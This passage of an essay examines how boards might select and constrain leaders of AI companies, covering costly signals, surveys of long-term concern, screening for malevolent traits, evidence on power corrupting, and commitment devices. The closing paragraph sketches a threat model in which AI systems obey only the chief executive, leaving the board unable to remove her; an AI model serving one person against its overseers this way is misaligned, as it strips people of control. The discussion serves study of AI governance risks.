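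Most of the error comes from the 900 candidates who aren't sincere. Passing all 100 sincere candidates would raise the sincere share of those who pass to only 27%, while passing just 10% of the others would raise it to 47%. It is hard to screen out that many by asking better questions, particularly now that anyone can rehearse the answers with a chatbot.

A costly signal is an act that shows a person's values because someone without those values would be unwilling to make the sacrifice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are sincere, and 50% of them have given such a signal, compared with 5% of the others. A board that looked only at the signal would be choosing among 50 sincere people and 45 others, so it would have a 53% chance of choosing a sincere one. If it used both tests and their errors were independent, the chance would be about 75%, but it would also turn away 60 of the 100 sincere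 candidates, including some who had never had shares to give up or a product to delay.

### What makes a signal costly

The idea comes from economics. In 1973 Michael Spence argued that employers could learn something about a worker from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able students found it harder to finish. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), which Altman complained about before OpenAI's board dismissed him, applies the idea to AI. It uses four types of signal, which Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) derives from two questions: whether the sender's loss comes now or later, and whether it depends on what she then does. The table gives examples of each type for the head of an AI company.

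| | Same cost whatever she does next | Cost depends on what she does next |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: she gives up her shares for good | Reducible cost: she hands over shares and gets them back if she keeps a promise |
| Paid later | Instalment cost: she delays a product and loses sales for months | Tied hands: she makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

Quek also tested how credible people found each type of signal. Sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands added credibility only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. A board could reasonably give little weight to a candidate's signature on an open letter, because signing costs almost nothing.

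Requiring a large sacrifice isn't enough, however, because the requirement has to deter the right people. Suppose the job is worth $100 million to each of two impostors. The first wants money and would get $90 million of that value from shares. The second wants control and would do the job for nothing. A rule against the chief executive owning shares would probably deter the first but wouldn't deter the second.

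Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find the same difficulty between states when they ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy them. A government that secretly planned to do so would gain even more from looking harmless than a peaceful one would, so it would accept any sunk cost that a peaceful government would, and then wait. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who expected to control the first superintelligence could consider giving away $10 billion a cheap way to look harmless.

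### What AI leaders have offered

Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. It later emerged that he had held a small indirect stake through investment funds, and he also owned parts of companies that did business with OpenAI. A leader who gives up shares can profit from the company in other ways, or accept shares later. Altman's arrangement is still some evidence that he wasn't running the company mainly for a share of its profits, but not evidence of how he would use control.

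Pledges to give wealth away are relatively easy to make and to break. The Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to donate at least half their fortunes, isn't legally binding. Sam Bankman-Fried signed it in 2022, a few months before FTX collapsed. Anthropic's founders have pledged more, 80% of their holdings, but their control rests on a separate share that they own jointly. A founder who cared mostly about control would therefore lose little that mattered to them by keeping the promise.

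Delaying a product costs more. Toner and her co-authors classed Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 as an instalment cost, because the company would keep losing customers while it waited. But an outsider can rarely tell whether a company is delaying for safety or because the product isn't ready or it lacks computing power. CSET warns that companies may see the cost of a signal differently from governments, and that officials can misread signals when they lack context. A delay is also easy to reverse. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and customers couldn't be sure from the earlier delay how it would handle the next model.

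Accepting an outside veto could be the strongest signal of the four, because it takes away some of the control that a power-seeker wants. In June 2023 Altman said of OpenAI's directors, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The board fired him five months later, but he was back within five days. A leader can also weaken the veto by giving it to friends, withholding information from its holders, or waiting for their terms to end. She gives up control only if the holders are independent, know what the company is doing, and could keep their positions in a conflict with her.

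Signals also lose their value once people know they work. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists this among the main problems for companies that want to show good intentions, along with how easily others can fake a signal and how its meaning varies with context. If boards began to reward the costly act in the example, ambitious candidates would start to perform it. Once 20% of insincere candidates did so, the share of sincere people among those performing it would fall from 53% to 22%, slightly lower than with the interview.

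Concern for the long-term future is easiest to judge from what people did when they expected no reward. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept them because OpenAI dropped its threat to take them after journalists reported it, but he couldn't have counted on that. Few candidates for a top post have faced such a test, and those who pass it by resigning are no longer in line to run the company.

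### Asking people how much they care

Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire to measure long-term concern directly, with seven statements such as "We should always have in view not only the present but also future generations." At first almost everyone agreed with almost every statement, and average agreement was at least 5.5 out of 7 even for people living 10,000 years from now. Participants then rated each statement from 0 to 100 for several periods side by side, up to a million years ahead, and most people's concern was lower for more distant periods.

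Between 17% and 23% of participants scored high for every period. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) put the figure at roughly 25% of Americans on an older scale. But 63% of participants in one of the newer studies called themselves longtermists after reading a short description of the idea. If a board asked candidates whether they were longtermists, many who said yes would not score high for every period.

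High scorers do behave somewhat differently. In the last study, 1,197 people could search pages of two-digit numbers for any with an odd first digit and an even second digit. Each completed page earned 10 to 30 cents for a charity that works to protect humanity's long-term future, and nothing for the participant. High scorers completed 3.25 pages on average and the others 2.08, but scores explained only about 4% of the variation in effort. If effort in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen high scorer would do more than a randomly chosen person from the other group about six times in ten.

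In another task, people divided 100 points of moral concern among a dozen groups. High scorers gave 8.4 points to future generations and 61 to family and others close to them. Everyone else gave 4.3 and 70. High scorers therefore gave future generations about twice as much weight as other people did, but still only a small share of the total. That might be enough to change a decision about extinction, where the number of future people is enormous, but it is far from impartial concern.

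Concern for future generations seems fairly durable in ordinary life. *Toward a psychology of intergenerational futures thinking* reports two studies that followed people for a year and found this concern highly stable. It predicted how much collective action for the future they reported, such as campaigning, but not how much they gave to charity in general. However, none of the participants had to choose between future generations and a career, and none had a reason to lie. A candidate for chief executive could fake concern by scoring 100 on every item.

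### Who competes for power

Candidates who reach a board have already won many contests. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a forum post, argues that the people who most want power and fight most viciously for it tend to get it. A small advantage in each contest would be enough to produce this result. If 5% of a company's staff craved power, and each was twice as likely as any other colleague to win each promotion, they would hold 46% of the posts four promotions up.

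Studies of ordinary companies suggest a weaker effect. In 2010 Paul Babiak and colleagues reported that about 4% of 203 American managers reached the usual cut-off for psychopathy, compared with about 1% of the public, though the companies weren't a random sample. Karen Landay and colleagues pooled the available research in 2019 and found that people with psychopathic traits were only slightly more likely to become leaders. In 2020 Cameron Anderson and colleagues published two studies that measured people's personalities before they started work and checked their positions about 14 years later. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had gained no more power than others. Their aggression helped them, but this was cancelled out by their lack of generosity to colleagues who might have supported them.

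AI companies may be less reassuring, because several of their leaders founded the company instead of being promoted to lead it. A person who sets out to build superintelligence has to want to be in charge of something extraordinary, whether for good or bad reasons. The forum post suggests that an international AI project could give power only to people of incorruptibly good character, but acknowledges that nearly every method of choosing leaders already has that aim and that lying candidates, private deals and coups often defeat it.

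### Keeping dangerous people out

A more modest aim is to exclude the worst candidates. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann discuss people who score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples, and argue that such a person running an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs, make threats and, if the system obeyed them, use it to rule permanently.

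They accept that ideology and political instability may explain much of what dictators did, but doubt that personality was irrelevant. One of their sources found that US presidents rated as more altruistic were less likely to use military force. But the specialists who rated them knew their records, so the ratings may partly reflect the decisions they are supposed to explain.

Dangerous people are hard to detect because most research on psychopaths studies prisoners, who were caught. The most dangerous people control their impulses and can lie convincingly in interviews and questionnaires. Many dictators presented themselves as selfless visionaries working for the greater good, and a candidate pretending to care about later generations would do the same.

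Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that are hard to manipulate. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, though he may have charmed or bribed some of them. Investigators could check his past as thoroughly as they do for a top-secret clearance, which can involve interviewing former spouses and neighbours and reviewing psychiatric records. Brain scans might one day detect pleasure at other people's pain, but that would take much more research. They also recommend political measures such as protecting democracy and reducing polarisation. Where competition favours the ruthless, choosing leaders by lottery could also help, since they would on average be no more malevolent than the population they come from.

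They acknowledge that a government could label its opponents psychopaths, that a test could penalise people for traits they can't change, and that any test will make mistakes. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours says the problem may be among the best to work on for the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priorities.

Excluding bad candidates is easier than selecting good ones. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a background check catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 124 people, of whom only 28 are malevolent. That is unfair to the other 96, but the board still has 876 candidates, and the malevolent share among them has fallen from 4% to 1.4%. A board filling one post can tolerate rejecting many good people by mistake, but not accepting many bad ones, as happened with the interview.

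Decisions to exclude someone can also draw on more evidence, because cruel and deceitful people leave behind injured colleagues, lawsuits and broken agreements. People who disagree about the far future can still agree to keep a sadist out, so the objection that a network is seeking power for its own values is much weaker.

But if the malevolent candidates evade the check four times in five, their share falls only to 3.6%. Even the better check barely changes the share of candidates with deep long-term concern. If all 100 of these candidates are decent people and face the same 10% risk of being wrongly flagged, their share rises from 10% to 10.3%. The board would be safer from a tyrant but would most likely appoint someone like Grace's project leader, a decent person who still deploys to save her career.

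### Does power change people?

Philip Zimbardo's 1971 Stanford prison experiment is the most famous evidence that power corrupts, but also some of the weakest. Students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days. Recordings later showed that the organisers had encouraged the guards to be tough. When Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study with the BBC in 2001, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

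Later laboratory claims have also failed when retested. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had just recalled having power over someone were more likely to draw an E on their foreheads that looked right to themselves but backwards to others. This suggested that power makes people worse at seeing others' perspectives. A replication project at 20 universities, published in 2016, didn't find the effect. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that holding a powerful pose made them take more risks, but Eva Ranehill and colleagues found no such effect among 200 people.

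Experiments that give people real control over money are more convincing. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders decide how much to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options more often chose payouts that gave themselves more but left the group as a whole with less. People who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. A board should fear something similar, since a good character test beforehand would have let it correctly identify the honest leaders, and it would still have been too optimistic about them.

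Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2012. They found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it mattered a great deal. Their samples were small, but if they are right, power strengthens existing differences between people, which makes choosing carefully who gets it more valuable.

Field studies compare politicians who barely won with those who barely lost, since the two groups should have been much alike before the election. Raymond Fisman and colleagues found that the declared wealth of winners in India grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than that of runners-up. The difference may reflect new opportunities more than a change of character. In Zambia, Daniel Enemark and colleagues had narrow winners and losers play games with money, and found that holding office made politicians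 more inclined to return favours. This inclination helps politicians keep agreements with rivals, but it might make a chief executive feel indebted to the investors who backed her.

Wealth alone doesn't seem to reduce concern for the future. In *Poverty and Concern for the Future* (2026), researchers randomly gave some of 1,264 Americans more resources than others. Those who received more gave more to future generations, though not a larger share of what they had.

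All this evidence comes from small or familiar kinds of power. Patell and Guest point out that controlling very advanced AI would be far outside any official's experience, so good conduct beforehand is weaker evidence of later conduct. They call this the "type shift problem", in which a signal can be honest when sent but still mislead because the sender's aims later change.

### How a leader's choices can change when her values don't

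Executives can become more willing to risk a catastrophe as their shares gain value, even if they care about preventing it as much as before. Suppose an executive would give up $100 million to prevent a catastrophe, and expects a delay to cut her company's share price by 10%. If she owns $1 million in shares, the delay costs her $100,000, so she accepts it whenever it averts a risk above 0.1%. If the shares rise until her stake is worth $100 million, the same delay costs her $10 million, and she accepts it only if the risk is above 10%.

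Executives also face pressure from colleagues. *People prefer joint outcome prosocial resource distribution towards future others* examines why people express concern for later generations but seldom act on it in experiments. One possible reason is that they fear criticism from the people around them, who would have to give something up. An executive who delays a release has to explain the delay immediately to staff who have spent a year on the work, and the future people who might benefit can't thank her. Rivalry makes the delay harder to explain, since she may appear to be giving the market to a competitor her staff distrust.

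A company's values can also change while each employee's stay the same. Suppose half the senior staff are deeply worried about AI, and each year 20% of them resign, compared with 10% of the others. If nobody replaces those who leave, the worried staff make up 36% of those remaining after five years. Each resignation may be a sincere and credible sign of concern, because the person gives up a job, but the resignations gradually leave the company to people who haven't shown concern in this way.

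Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, doubt that longtermist values can become permanent while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. Their claim is about society as a whole, but executives also have many occasions to favour their families and teams, or themselves over a rival.

### Holding leaders to their earlier values

If a board can't count on a leader's values to last, it can try to make her keep promises she made while she still held them. A public promise is the weakest way to do this, as Anthropic showed when it loosened its commitment to pause. A financial penalty is stronger. For example, a chief executive could place most of her shares in escrow with an independent party and forfeit them if she released a model over the safety committee's objection. Patell and Guest think reducible costs of this kind are among the more promising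 signals between states, because they work even when nobody wants to punish whoever breaks a promise. But the penalty has to exceed what she would gain by breaking her promise. Losing shares worth $10 billion won't deter someone who expects to control a superintelligence, and if AI brings enormous growth, sums that look huge today may seem trivial later.

The gain from breaking an agreement is largest when progress is fastest. Forethought warns that during an intelligence explosion, a country that had agreed to go slowly could be strongly tempted to speed up in secret and overtake its competitor before anyone found out. A company would face the same temptation, so the escrow holders would need to see its internal work as it happened.

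A more drastic approach is to remove the option altogether, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". For example, a country might build AI systems that refuse to help it attack others, whoever gives the order. Nobody yet knows how to make a system refuse reliably, or how to prove to outsiders that no second, more obedient system exists. A guarantee that held could also lock in a bad principle. A chief executive who had bound herself never to deploy above a 1% risk might regret it if a rival were about to release something far worse.

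So most commitments need a way out, and a leader whose values have changed will look for it. One remedy is to delay when changes take effect. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, a change in the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next House election. If changes to an AI company's safety rules took effect only after a year, its leaders could still correct a rule that turned out to be bad, but they couldn't repeal one in time to release a model next month.

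As a last resort, a board can remove the chief executive. It can do this even if those who appointed her misjudged her, and it can act on what she has done instead of what she once said. But directors have to use this power while the company still depends on people. Once AI systems do the work and obey only the chief executive, the board could vote to dismiss her but have nobody left to carry out the decision.
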